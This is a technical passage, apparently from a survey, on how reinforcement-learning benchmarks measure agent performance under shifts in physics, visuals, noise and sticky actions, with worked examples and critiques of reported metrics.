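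The random version of Hopper draws its three parameters independently, so any combination within their ranges can occur in training. In the extreme version, all three parameters are outside those ranges at once. If each parameter can be below, inside or above its training range, there are 27 kinds of combination. The random version covers one and the extreme version covers eight. The benchmark omits the other 18, in which some parameters are inside their ranges and some are outside.

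*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) includes a test with one physical parameter inside the training range and another outside it. In one of its tasks, an agent uses a cup to catch a ball on a string, and either gravity or the string's length is outside the range.

A test point can also be unfamiliar even when every parameter is inside its training range. Kirk and colleagues give an example with friction and gravity. In some training episodes friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and in the others gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. The agent has trained with friction at 0.5 and with gravity at 0.5, but never with both at 0.5 in the same episode.

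On level ground, a foot's maximum grip is proportional to friction times gravity. In training this product never falls below 0.5. When friction and gravity are both 0.5, the product is 0.25, so the agent has less grip than it ever had in training. When both are 0.8, the product is 0.64, a level of grip that did occur in training.

Kirk and colleagues use the term "combinatorial interpolation" for tests on new combinations of familiar values. They define it using the convex hull of the training points, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. In this example the hull is a triangle containing the points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. The point (0.8, 0.8) is inside the hull, but (0.5, 0.5) is outside, even though Kirk and colleagues list it as an example. Because the definition and the example are inconsistent, papers that use the term should also list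 the combinations tested.

Some parameters have no useful middle values. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), several tasks have a parameter, either +1 or −1, that can reverse the agent's motors, so that a command to push left pushes right. At 0, the motors wouldn't respond at all, so a test isn't necessarily easy just because its parameter value lies between the training values.

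### Grading states by whether the agent can reach them

An agent can also fail when the physics is unchanged but it finds itself in an unfamiliar state. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, grade test states by how a trained agent could get to them:

- On-policy states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the normal start.
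- Off-policy states are those it doesn't normally meet, but that some other policy could reach from the same start.
- Unreachable states are valid states that no policy could reach from the normal start.

For example, an agent that starts at the left edge of a grid and moves right at every step can never reach the cells directly above its start. It could still reach the goal from one of those cells if an experimenter placed it there.

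Witty and colleagues call good performance in these three cases repetition, interpolation and extrapolation. The last two terms refer to states in their work, but to parameter ranges in Packer's benchmark.

The researchers tested the idea on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by covering line segments and avoids five enemies. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future return from each action. To produce off-policy states, they let the agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then forced 10 or 20 random actions, or they gave it control partway through a game played by a human or another agent. To produce unreachable states, they edited the game before it began by removing enemies, shifting one along its path, adding a line segment, marking up to four segments as already covered, or moving the player's starting position.

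Small edits could greatly reduce the agent's reward. In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut it by about a factor of ten, even though this left less of the level to complete. Covered segments and new starting positions caused the worst failures, and the agent often stayed still until an enemy caught it.

The edits did not make the games too hard to learn. New agents trained with covered segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%. An agent trained with fewer enemies earned only 14%, but removing enemies should make the game easier, so that agent probably trained badly and is a poor reference.

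Witty and colleagues also compared the return the network predicted with the return the agent then earned. In the normal game, the errors were small and centred on zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the predictions were always too high, and the error tended to be largest where the agent earned least.

Longer training raised the score in the normal game but slightly reduced generalisation. Starting each training episode with up to 50 random actions helped most, and almost doubled the reward in the edited games and in games the agent took over from human players.

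This grading depends on the policy, since a state that one agent visits in every game may be new to another. It therefore can't serve as a distance between two environments. It also assumes that the dynamics stay the same. Witty and colleagues treat a change in dynamics, such as stronger gravity, as a separate problem.

### Ratios and decibels

Once an experimenter has scores at several parameter values, there are different ways to express the loss. Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024), in *Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments*, add two measures to the plain difference:

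ratio = test return / training return

decibels = 10 · log₁₀(ratio)

Suppose an agent has a return of 800 in training and is tested in three environments:

| Test return | Difference | Ratio | Decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.50 | −3 |
| 80 | 720 | 0.10 | −10 |
| 8 | 792 | 0.01 | −20 |

The ratio is one minus the relative gap, so it contains the same information. It makes requirements easy to state, such as keeping at least 95% of the training return, and allows comparisons between tasks with different reward scales. Decibels make the differences between severe failures easier to see. For example, differences in return of 720 and 792 look similar, but the second agent kept only a tenth as much of its return as the first. Whether that matters depends on the task, since both agents may be useless.

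Decibels are also better for averaging because equal proportional gains and losses cancel out. If an agent's return doubles in one environment and halves in another, the average ratio is 1.25, which looks like an improvement, while the average in decibels is zero. However, the logarithm requires positive returns and becomes unstable near zero, so Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska had to leave some decibel results out of one chart.

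One study trained agents at default settings and then varied one parameter per task, in 20 steps from 10% to 200% of its default. Performance usually fell as the parameter moved away from its default, but PPO's return in the walking tasks rose as the hip motors became stronger, probably because PPO had not learned to walk well during training. Neither a ratio nor a decibel value shows that an agent already performed poorly at the default settings.

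The published averages call for some caution. On one CartPole task, the SAC algorithm has an average ratio of 1.44 with a standard deviation of zero. If its return was the same in every setting, including the training setting, the ratio should be 1. The figures in the table fit a single reference return of about 695 for all tasks and algorithms, rather than each agent's own training return.

Researchers still use the ratio under other names. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) reports "return retention" for simulated robots with 1.5 times the gravity or mass, or twice the friction or damping. Average retention ranged from 69.4% to 82.3% across four exploration methods. With the best of these methods, a running robot's retention exceeded 100% when its mass increased.

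### How recent benchmarks choose their test values

Recent benchmarks space their test values differently. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four levels from the existing ODRL benchmark, which set gravity or friction to 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 times the original value. Testing four levels takes little compute but leaves performance unknown at most values of gravity or friction.

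*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies mass or friction by 1.5 to the power λ, with λ evenly spaced from −2 to 2, which gives multipliers from 0.44 to 2.25. Because each step changes the parameter by the same factor, halving and doubling are equally far from the default, whereas on a linear scale doubling would be twice as far. Multipliers from 0.66 to 1.52 count as in-distribution, and the out-of-distribution tests use 0.44 to 0.53 and 1.95 to 2.25. The gaps between these ranges make the out-of-distribution tests clearly different from training, but performance may begin to fall within the gaps, where it isn't tested.

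In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents train at the default settings, and a single multiplier from 0.1 to 3 scales two parameters together. The sweep therefore never pairs a low value of one parameter with a high value of the other. The method uses scores from the scaled environments to adjust the training reward, so they are not a fully held-out test set.

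### The shape of a degradation curve

In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) measured full curves for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, by separately scaling mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times their default values in steps of 0.1. They counted 0.8 to 1.2 as inside the training range.

PPO performed well inside the training range but collapsed outside it. Varying the parameters during training let PPO tolerate larger shifts, but its performance still collapsed eventually. Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, which concentrates training on difficult physics, declined only modestly at the extremes. Returns dropped towards the edges of the training range even when training had sampled the whole range evenly.

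The curves were asymmetrical and not always smooth. RAPO did better with inertia at 0.5 than at 0.6. The curves were flat when friction was at or above its default, which Kim and Sreenath attribute to the frictional force no longer changing. Raising the friction setting from 1.0 to 1.5 therefore increased the shift intensity but had almost no effect on how the robot moved.

Kim and Sreenath also tested a drone carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. At test, they doubled both maximums and the random disturbances. PPO's average tracking error rose from 7.5 to 18.2 cm, and it crashed in 40% of episodes. EPOpt had a larger error than PPO inside the training range (9.1 cm) but a smaller one outside it (13.9 cm), and it crashed in 16% of episodes. RAPO's error rose from 7.6 to 9.4 cm without any crashes. The averages exclude episodes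 that ended in a crash, so the error alone makes PPO look better than it was.

Whether a test value lies above or below the training range can matter as much as how far outside it lies. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, chose pole length for their CartPole tests because very short and very long poles are both difficult, whereas usually only one extreme of gravity or force is. They report separate results for lengths below, inside and above the training range. With ordinary training, performance on poles longer than any in training often peaked early and then fell as the policy specialised. Changing the pole's length during each training episode reduced this drop.

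A degradation curve depends on when the experimenter freezes the policy. Mráz and Biedenkapp use the policy from the end of training, because picking the best earlier version would require knowing the test results in advance.

A shift in one property can also lower success rates across the whole tested range of another. *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) plots the success rates of three simulated four-legged robots against friction, body mass and sideways pushes, and marks the training limits. For one robot, the Laikago, no training method kept a high success rate across the tests. The researchers attribute this to the robot's body, which differed substantially from those in training.

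## KAGE-Bench: changing one visual feature at a time

A visual shift alters only what the agent sees, whereas changing a robot's mass or the friction of the floor alters what its actions do. If someone repaints the wall behind a robot, the task stays the same, but a policy trained on camera images may fail. The cause of such a failure is often hard to find because many benchmarks change several things together. A new Procgen level, for example, can have a new background and a new arrangement of obstacles. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, built a platform game in which they can change one visual feature without changing the others.

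### One game, 34 pairs of settings

The character runs to the right over uneven ground and has to jump at the right moments. At each time step, the agent receives a single colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and presses any combination of left, right and jump. Every episode lasts 500 time steps and counts as a success if the character covers a distance of at least 490. A perfect run covers about 500. By default, the agent earns 0.2 for each unit of new ground. It loses 10 whenever it presses jump, 5 whenever it makes no horizontal progress, and 0.1 at every time step.

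Cherepanov and colleagues defined 34 pairs of settings, one for training and one for testing. The dynamics and rewards are the same within each pair, and only one aspect of the picture differs. The pairs fall into six groups:

- Filters change the whole image, for example its brightness, hue or graininess.
- Effects add coloured lights to the scene.
- Layout changes the colour of the ground.
- Background replaces what is behind the ground, such as a plain colour or a picture.
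- Distractors add moving shapes or other characters that do nothing.
- Agent changes the shape or colour of the character itself.

All of these count as changes in observations here, because the game's state includes only what matters for control, such as the character's position.

### Why a new picture amounts to a new policy

The policy chooses actions from images, but its actions take effect in the underlying game. Cherepanov and colleagues combine the two steps into what they call the induced state policy:

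π_ξ(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

Here ξ is the visual setting, O_ξ(o | s) is the probability that state s produces image o, and the sum runs over all possible images. The result is the probability of each action in each state, averaged over the images that state can produce.

Suppose there are two states, flat ground and a ledge ahead, and two images, one with a visible edge and one without. The trained policy jumps with probability 0.9 if it sees an edge and 0.1 if it doesn't. In training, the edge is visible whenever there is a ledge. At test, a bright light hides it in 80% of images. The probability of jumping at a ledge is then:

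training: 1 × 0.9 = 0.90

test: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

On flat ground, the agent jumps with probability 0.1 in both cases. A second agent that knew the true state and jumped with probability 0.26 at ledges and 0.1 on flat ground would do exactly as well as the agent with the obscured view.

The theorem in *KAGE-Bench* generalises this example. Running the image policy under a visual setting gives every sequence of states and actions the same probability as running the induced state policy in the underlying game. The two therefore have the same expected return, distance travelled and success rate. A visual generalisation gap is the difference in performance between two induced state policies in the same game.

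*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) contains an earlier version of the idea, that a fixed policy and a fixed change to its observations can be merged into a single policy. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) restates a bound from the same framework. When an adversary picks the worst observation within a permitted range, the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the true and the altered observation. In the ledge example, hiding the edge lowers the probability of jumping from 0.9 to 0.1, a distance of 0.8. The bound depends on how different the two images look only through the range of permitted changes.

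The theorem holds only for policies without memory, because its proof assumes that nothing but the current image affects the choice of action. An agent with memory might have seen the edge one image earlier and jump even though the light now hides it. Its action then depends on earlier images as well as the present state, so a single jump probability per state can't reproduce its behaviour. The visual shift still changes only the agent's behaviour, not the game. Cherepanov and colleagues accordingly trained their main agents on single images, whereas many researchers give agents the last few.

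A background that the game picks at random and keeps for a whole episode causes a similar problem. Suppose each level has two ledges with one attempt at each, and an agent always jumps at ledges on a black background but never on a white one. If half the episodes have a black background, the agent finishes half of all episodes. A merged policy that jumps with probability 0.5 at each ledge would finish only a quarter. One therefore has to apply the theorem to each background separately and then average the results.

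### Losses from 21% to 87%

Cherepanov and colleagues trained agents with PPO and a small image-processing network. For each pair, they did ten training runs of 25 million time steps, each with a different random seed. During each run, they tested the current policy on both settings about five times, with 128 episodes each time. The whole benchmark took about 500 hours of GPU time.

The table gives average success rates and the relative losses of success and distance.

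| Group | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, test setting | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

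Results within a group can differ widely from the group's average. Agents trained on a black background and tested on random visual noise fell from 90% success to 1%, a relative loss of 98.9%. Agents trained on three background pictures and tested on a fourth went from 77% to 78%. The average loss for the background group was 53.3%, but no pair in it was close to that figure. The five pairs with black backgrounds in training lost between 92% and 99%, and the other five lost at most 19%.

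Training with even one background picture made a great difference. Agents trained on a single picture lost only 9.6% of their success when tested on another. A plausible reason is that a plain black background is the same across the screen, so an agent trained on it doesn't need to learn to ignore it.

Results also vary a lot between training runs. All nine filter pairs use the same training setting, without filters, but average success in that setting ranged from 60% to 100%. Some runs had apparently not learned the game at all. Dividing by the training score partly corrects for this, but differences of a few points between pairs probably mean little.

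### More colours and more distractors

Cherepanov and colleagues also increased the visual change in stages. They trained agents on a black background, then tested them on black alone, on black and white, and on sets that added red, green and blue one at a time. Success fell with each added colour.

This curve is easy to misread because it can fall even if all the new colours are equally hard. Each episode has one background, and the episodes are divided equally among the colours, so black, the training colour, makes up a shrinking share of the test as colours are added. If an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes on black and none on any other colour, its average success will be 90%, 45%, 30%, 22.5% and 18% as the set grows from one colour to five. The total variation distance between the training and test backgrounds is 1 − 1/k for k colours, so in this example the drop in success is exactly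 proportional to the distance. Separate scores for each colour would be more informative.

The distractor test doesn't have this problem, because every episode at a given level contains the same number of distractors. The agents trained without distractors, and the test added up to 11 shapes that matched the character's shape and colour. Success fell as more shapes were added, from 75% with none to 6% with seven.

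The effect of distractors also depends on how they look and move. When the agent played as a skeleton, other characters standing in the scenery barely affected its success, even if they were skeletons too. Characters that moved along with the camera reduced its success by 14.4% if they had varied appearances and by 31.4% if they were all skeletons. The number of distractors is therefore a useful measure of shift intensity only when their type stays the same.

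### Distance, return and success

Distance fell much less than success in every group. With a filter that removed all colour, average distance fell from 499 to 436 while success fell from 100% to 2%. With a filter that randomly altered the colours at every time step, average distance rose from 407 to 421 while success fell from 80% to 7%.

The strict definition of success explains much of this. An agent must cover 490 units in 500 time steps, and the character covers about one unit per step at best, so an agent that loses more than about ten steps fails. If the threshold were 400, the average colourless run would pass. Cherepanov and colleagues chose 490 because it means nearly completing the best possible run, and they state that they did not tune it to exaggerate the gaps. Still, a success rate of 2% here means that the agents were too slow or got held up, though most of them could run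 and jump.

Similar drops in return can accompany very different drops in success. When the ground changed from cyan to red, average return fell by 161 points and success fell from 86% to 32%. When one background picture replaced another, return fell by 170 points but success fell only from 94% to 85%. Return includes penalties for jumping, and 17 unnecessary jumps would lower it by 170 points without necessarily slowing the character down.

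Success rate is the better main measure of whether the agent can still do the task, but it can also mislead. A policy that holds right and jump at every time step succeeds in 59% of episodes without using the image. In 25 of the 34 pairs, the trained agents had a lower success rate than that in the test setting. The blind policy's average return is about −5,000, because it incurs the jump penalty 500 times. Random actions get a return of about −3,900 and never succeed. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore recommend reading success and return together.

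### Best scores and chosen pairs

For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues took the highest value each measure reached at any point in training, rather than its value for the final policy. The published scores are averages of these maxima over the ten seeds. They wanted to know how well a method could transfer at its best, without the result depending on an arbitrary stopping point.

The drawback is that the best training score and the best test score can come from different points in a run. Suppose that halfway through a run, a policy has a success rate of 90% in training and 60% at test, and that at the end it has 100% and 10%. The best scores are 100% and 60%, a loss of 40%, but the final policy's loss is 90%. The losses in the table are therefore probably smaller than those of the final policies.

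Cherepanov and colleagues varied the visual settings in a trial with their PPO agent, then selected pairs that ranged from mild to severe for that agent. A different selection would have given different group averages, and they caution against treating the order of the groups as a general ranking.

Their follow-up supports this caution. They retrained agents on eight of the hardest pairs while covering random parts of the image with coloured rectangles, one of the methods that had helped in CoinRun. Training success rose to 100% on all eight, and the relative loss shrank on seven. With seven lookalike distractors, for example, it fell from 92% to 66%. But when the ground changed colour, the loss grew from 62.8% to 96%, so one of the milder of the eight changes became one of the worst.

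Agents trained with four other methods, which crop or shift the image, barely learned the game (about 1% success). Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that moving the image destroys the information about position that an agent needs to time its jumps.

### What "easy" and "hard" mean in RL-ViGen

Other visual benchmarks cover more realistic tasks but grade their shifts less precisely. *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to drive, walk, navigate buildings and control robot arms and hands, then tested them under visual changes labelled "easy", "hard" and, for some tasks, "medium". Wibowo and colleagues later calculated the relative losses, using their approximate training scores.

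These are the results for three methods with a simulated robot hand. Each entry gives the success rate, followed by the relative loss.

| Method | Training | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 65% (24%) | 60% (30%) | 71% (17%) | 16% (81%) |
| SGQN | 89% | 62% (30%) | 32% (64%) | 73% (18%) | 51% (43%) |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 61% (32%) | 22% (76%) |

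PIE-G uses an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Going from easy to hard increased its loss of success by 6 points for colour and by 64 points for the camera. SGQN, which trains the agent to rely on the parts of the image that matter most for its decisions, lost more than PIE-G under the hard colour change but kept most of its success under the hard camera change. Yuan and colleagues think this is because SGQN makes the agent more aware of the shapes and relative positions of objects.

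The labels don't rank the changes consistently across methods. The easy colour change was worse than the hard camera change for VRL3, a method designed for robot hand tasks, whereas the hard camera change was by far the worst of the four for PIE-G.

Each label, such as "hard", refers to a list of settings for a particular task, so it is not a unit of shift. For the camera, "hard" means larger changes in position, direction and field of view. For the robot arm, each level adds new kinds of change: first a different background, then moving light and a recoloured arm, then a video playing behind the scene. Yuan and colleagues call the level with the video "hard" in their results but "extreme" in their description of the settings, where "hard" is the level below.

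The same difficulty label can also mean very different losses in different tasks. With the SRM method, the easy level reduced a driving agent's return by about 3% and a walking robot's by about 53%. A paper that reports robustness to "hard" visual shifts therefore needs to list the actual settings.

The agents in *RL-ViGen* receive the last three images at every step, so the theorem about induced policies doesn't apply to them as it stands. This also makes these results harder to compare with *KAGE-Bench*.

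### The numerical scales of the Distracting Control Suite

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), an earlier benchmark, used numbers instead of such labels. It added visual distractions to six simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk, and set each kind of distraction on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera setting of 1 lets the camera move up to 90 degrees around the scene, and a setting of 0.2 lets it move up to 18 degrees, with matching changes in tilt and distance. The colour setting is the largest permitted change in an object's red, green or blue value. The background setting is the weight of a video image blended with the original backdrop.

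Stone and colleagues trained agents without distractions and then raised the intensity of each distraction separately. The best methods lost half their score at an intensity of about 0.2 for the camera, 0.6 for colour and less than 0.1 for the background. Here too, equal intensities do not produce equally large shifts. But because the scales are continuous, an experimenter can compare kinds of change by finding the intensity at which an agent loses half its score, though the comparison would hold only for the agents tested.

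Stone and colleagues also pointed the camera away from the task to measure what an agent can score without useful vision. With moderate, moving distractions of all three kinds, even agents trained with them scored barely higher than this blind baseline.

Their results also suggest a limit to changing one feature at a time. They trained and tested agents with each distraction alone and then with all three together. With mild, moving distractions, one method kept 80% of its normal score under camera changes, 97% under colour changes and 87% under background changes. If the effects were independent, it would keep 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.87, or about 68%, under all three, but it kept only 42%. The combined score was lower than the product in all 16 comparisons, which covered four methods, two levels of difficulty, and still and moving distractions. Isolated tests like those in *KAGE-Bench* can identify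 which visual change makes an agent fail, but multiplying their results may badly underestimate the loss when several features change at once.

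## Robust-Gymnasium: noise in observations, actions and rewards

A robot's sensor may report a joint angle that is slightly off, and its motor may push harder than the policy commanded. These errors can change at every time step, whereas a new wall colour or a heavier torso usually stays the same for a whole episode. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark that adds such disturbances to more than 60 simulated tasks, most of them in robotics.

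### Where the disturbances enter

The benchmark has three program components called disruptors. The observation disruptor alters the state or the reward before the agent receives it. The action disruptor alters the agent's action before the environment carries it out, and the environment disruptor alters the environment itself. An experimenter can switch on several at once and choose among four modes:

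- Random disturbance adds noise drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) or uniform distribution.
- Adversarial disturbance lets an opponent choose the change, within a set limit, to make the agent do badly.
- Internal dynamic shift changes the robot's own body, such as the length of its torso.
- External disturbance changes its surroundings, for example with wind or a second robot arm that gets in the way.

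The modes overlap. A torso length drawn at random, for instance, is both a random disturbance and an internal shift.

The experimenter also decides how often a disturbance occurs, so a noise level means little without its frequency. Gu and colleagues tested PPO on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with noise added to its actions once every 50 steps, or 20 times in a 1,000-step episode. Reward still fell, and it fell further as the noise level rose from 0.01 to 0.1. In another test, observation noise of 0.15 hurt performance more when it was added every 50 steps than every 100.

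The disturbance can be present during both training and testing, or only during testing. The test-only setting measures how a policy performs under a disturbance it was not trained with.

### PPO with noisy sensors and noisy motors

Gu and colleagues trained PPO without noise on HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, and tested it with zero-mean Gaussian noise in its observations or its actions. In a separate experiment, they added noise to the rewards during training and tested the policies without noise. Wibowo and colleagues calculated the relative changes in score.

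| Noise | Standard deviation | Present in | Return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5,751 | – |
| Observations | 0.10 | Test | 901 | −84.3% |
| Observations | 0.15 | Test | 616 | −89.3% |
| Actions | 0.10 | Test | 3,790 | −34.1% |
| Actions | 0.15 | Test | 3,072 | −46.6% |
| Rewards | 0.10 | Training | 6,812 | +18.5% |
| Rewards | 0.15 | Training | 6,351 | +10.4% |

Observation noise removed most of the agent's performance, while action noise at the same settings removed less than half. Raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.15 increased the performance loss by 12 points for action noise but only 5 for observation noise, probably because little performance remained under observation noise at 0.10.

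*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up benchmark that shares some researchers with Robust-Gymnasium, uses reference scores of −280 for random actions and 12,135 for an expert on a newer version of HalfCheetah. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the expert scores 1, the undisturbed PPO agent scores only 0.49, and the agent with the strongest observation noise scores 0.07.

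Gu and colleagues typically used three random seeds for single-agent experiments. That is enough to take the collapse under observation noise seriously, but not a difference of a few hundred points.

### Why the reward scores answer a different question

A frozen policy doesn't use the reward, so adding noise to the reward at test time wouldn't change the agent's behaviour and would change the recorded score only slightly. Over 1,000 steps, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 typically adds or subtracts about 0.10 × √1,000, or 3 points.

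Reward noise can affect behaviour only during training, when the reward guides learning. The last two rows of the table therefore compare differently trained policies in the same noise-free environment to measure whether noisy rewards lead to a worse policy. The rows for observations and actions instead measure how much the performance of one trained policy drops when conditions change.

Gu and colleagues suggest that training with disturbances may improve performance in an ideal environment, but with so few runs the gain could also be due to chance. Their description of the experiment gives the higher noise level as 0.5 in one place and 0.15 in another.

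Zero-mean reward noise is also a mild change because it leaves every policy's expected return the same, and so doesn't affect which policy is best. A change of goal, such as from apples to any fruit, can.

### Why equal standard deviations are not equal shifts

A noise standard deviation of 0.10 means different things for observations and actions, so the table does not establish that PPO is more sensitive to noise in its observations than in its actions. HalfCheetah has six actions, each limited to between −1 and 1, so 0.10 is 5% of the range. Its observation consists of 17 positions, angles and velocities, which vary by very different amounts.

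The policy can also amplify an observation error. If it sets a motor to −5 times the measured angle, an error of 0.10 in the angle changes the action by 0.50, five times as much as an error of 0.10 in the action itself.

One remedy is to scale the noise to each observed quantity. Chen and colleagues offer noise with the standard deviation

σᵢ = c · σ̂ᵢ

where σ̂ᵢ is the usual spread of quantity i and c is the same for all quantities. With c = 0.10, an angle that normally varies by 0.2 gets noise of 0.02, and a velocity that varies by 5 gets noise of 0.5. This makes the quantities in an observation more comparable with one another, but it doesn't make observation noise comparable with action noise.

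The shape of the noise also matters. On Hopper, Chen and colleagues test Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 and uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10, which has a standard deviation of 0.10/√3, or about 0.058. Whether noise has any effect can also depend on where it enters. If a policy commands 1.5 and the motor's limit is 1, subtracting 0.2 before the limit applies changes nothing, but subtracting it afterwards reduces the action to 0.8.

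A constant error can do more harm than random errors, which average out. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) tests a robot hand with random errors in the measured positions of objects, first alone and then with a constant offset added, such as a badly calibrated camera might cause. Performance stayed above 60% with random errors of 3 cm, three times the level used in training. In a task with a syringe, larger offsets pushed performance below that of a baseline that had no object measurements and used only measurements of the hand's own position.

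### Noise during training

A policy trained without noise may collapse when it encounters noise, so the obvious response is to train with noise. Gu and colleagues found that PPO generally lost less performance when the disturbance was also present in training. But noise also makes learning harder, and results elsewhere are mixed.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments from 2022 in which PPO and SAC learned to balance a pole on a cart. As in HalfCheetah, observation noise was much more harmful than action noise. Agents trained with observation noise did worse than agents trained without it at every noise level used in testing.

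Action noise during training can also lower reward. *SafeExplorer* (2026) retrained a HalfCheetah agent at each noise level, with ten seeds. Average reward was 4,609 without noise, 4,212 at 0.05 and 2,813 at 0.10. The drop at 0.05 was within the variation between seeds, but the drop at 0.10 was 39%, slightly more than the 34% PPO lost when the same noise was present only at test time. Because the algorithms differ, this doesn't show that training with noise is useless, but it does show that a large loss can remain.

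*The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024) added measured amounts of noise to an environment's transition probabilities and used the amount of noise as a distance between environments. Some agents trained without the noise did better in the noisy environment than agents trained with it. The name comes from the question of whether a tennis player should practise indoors or in the wind.

One way to separate avoidable from unavoidable loss is to train a second agent in the test environment and treat its score as the best achievable. If noise prevents that agent from learning well, its score will be too low for this purpose.

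### Sticky actions: a setting that is also a distance

For some disturbances, the setting can be converted directly into a distance between environments. The best-known example is sticky actions, which Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed for Atari games in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. These games are almost entirely deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. To prevent this, at each time step the game repeats the previously executed action with probability p and executes the agent's new action with probability 1 − p. They recommend p = 0.25.

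Let P(a) be the distribution of next states if the game executes the new action a, and P(b) the distribution if it repeats the old action b. With sticky actions, the distribution becomes

(1 − p) · P(a) + p · P(b)

For any event, this differs from the original probability by p times the difference between P(b) and P(a). The same factor carries over to the total variation distance:

distance = p × (total variation distance between P(a) and P(b)) ≤ p

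A repeat probability of 0.25 thus moves the next-state distribution by at most 0.25. The distance is zero if the agent chooses the same action again, because then a = b. In a deterministic game, it is exactly 0.25 if the two actions lead to different states. By the same calculation, changing the repeat probability moves the distribution by at most the size of the change, so a change from 0.25 to 0.40 moves it by at most 0.15.

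Agents often choose an action once every four frames and hold it in between. The limit of 0.25 still applies to the whole four-frame decision, because the new action takes effect in the first frame with probability 0.75, and any repeat after that is a repeat of the new action.

Gaussian action noise has no such conversion. In a deterministic simulator, each action leads to one next state, and even tiny noise almost always leads to a slightly different one. The total variation distance between the next-state distributions with and without noise is therefore 1, whether the noise is 0.001 or 0.15. The Wasserstein distance is more useful here because it reflects how far apart the next states are.

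The limit for sticky actions applies to a single step, and small changes accumulate. If a memorised route has 20 moves, each different from the one before, the chance that the game executes all of them on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that stores the sequences it has tried and follows the best one. They compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which reacts to the screen.

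| Game | Brute, p = 0 | Brute, p = 0.25 | DQN, p = 0 | DQN, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five games when they were deterministic, but it lost most of its score in all five when actions became sticky. DQN never lost more than 11% of its score. Both faced the same change, so the difference in how much score they lost comes from how they play.

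These scores come from the last 100 episodes of training, and each agent trained with the same stickiness it was scored on. They therefore compare learning in two environments and don't measure how much a frozen policy loses when its environment changes. Machado and colleagues also reproduce an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that comes closer to measuring that. An agent that had memorised deterministic games did much worse once the games became slightly random. An agent trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better in the random ones.

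Two disturbances with nearly the same distance can differ in how dangerous they are. Instead of using sticky actions, which repeat the old action with probability p, a game could replace the new action with a random one at the same probability. With 18 actions and p = 0.25, the distance is at most 0.25 × 17/18, or about 0.24, because one draw in 18 gives the intended action. In Q*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single random action can send it over the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can protect itself by pressing nothing shortly before it reaches the edge.

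Randomising only the start of a game is a weaker test. Some experimenters make the agent wait a random number of steps before it can act, but the game is deterministic from then on. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well, and that the wait has no effect in Freeway.

### Random and worst-case disturbances

Random noise rarely pushes in the most harmful direction. Suppose a policy's action is the sum of 17 observed numbers, and each can be wrong by 0.02. If the errors are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the action typically changes by 0.02 × √17, or about 0.08. An adversary can give every error the same sign and change the action by 0.02 × 17, or 0.34. This is about four times the effect from errors of the same size, and the gap widens as the number of inputs grows.

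In practice, researchers look for harmful errors with the network's gradient, which shows how a small change to each input affects the output. The fast gradient sign method computes

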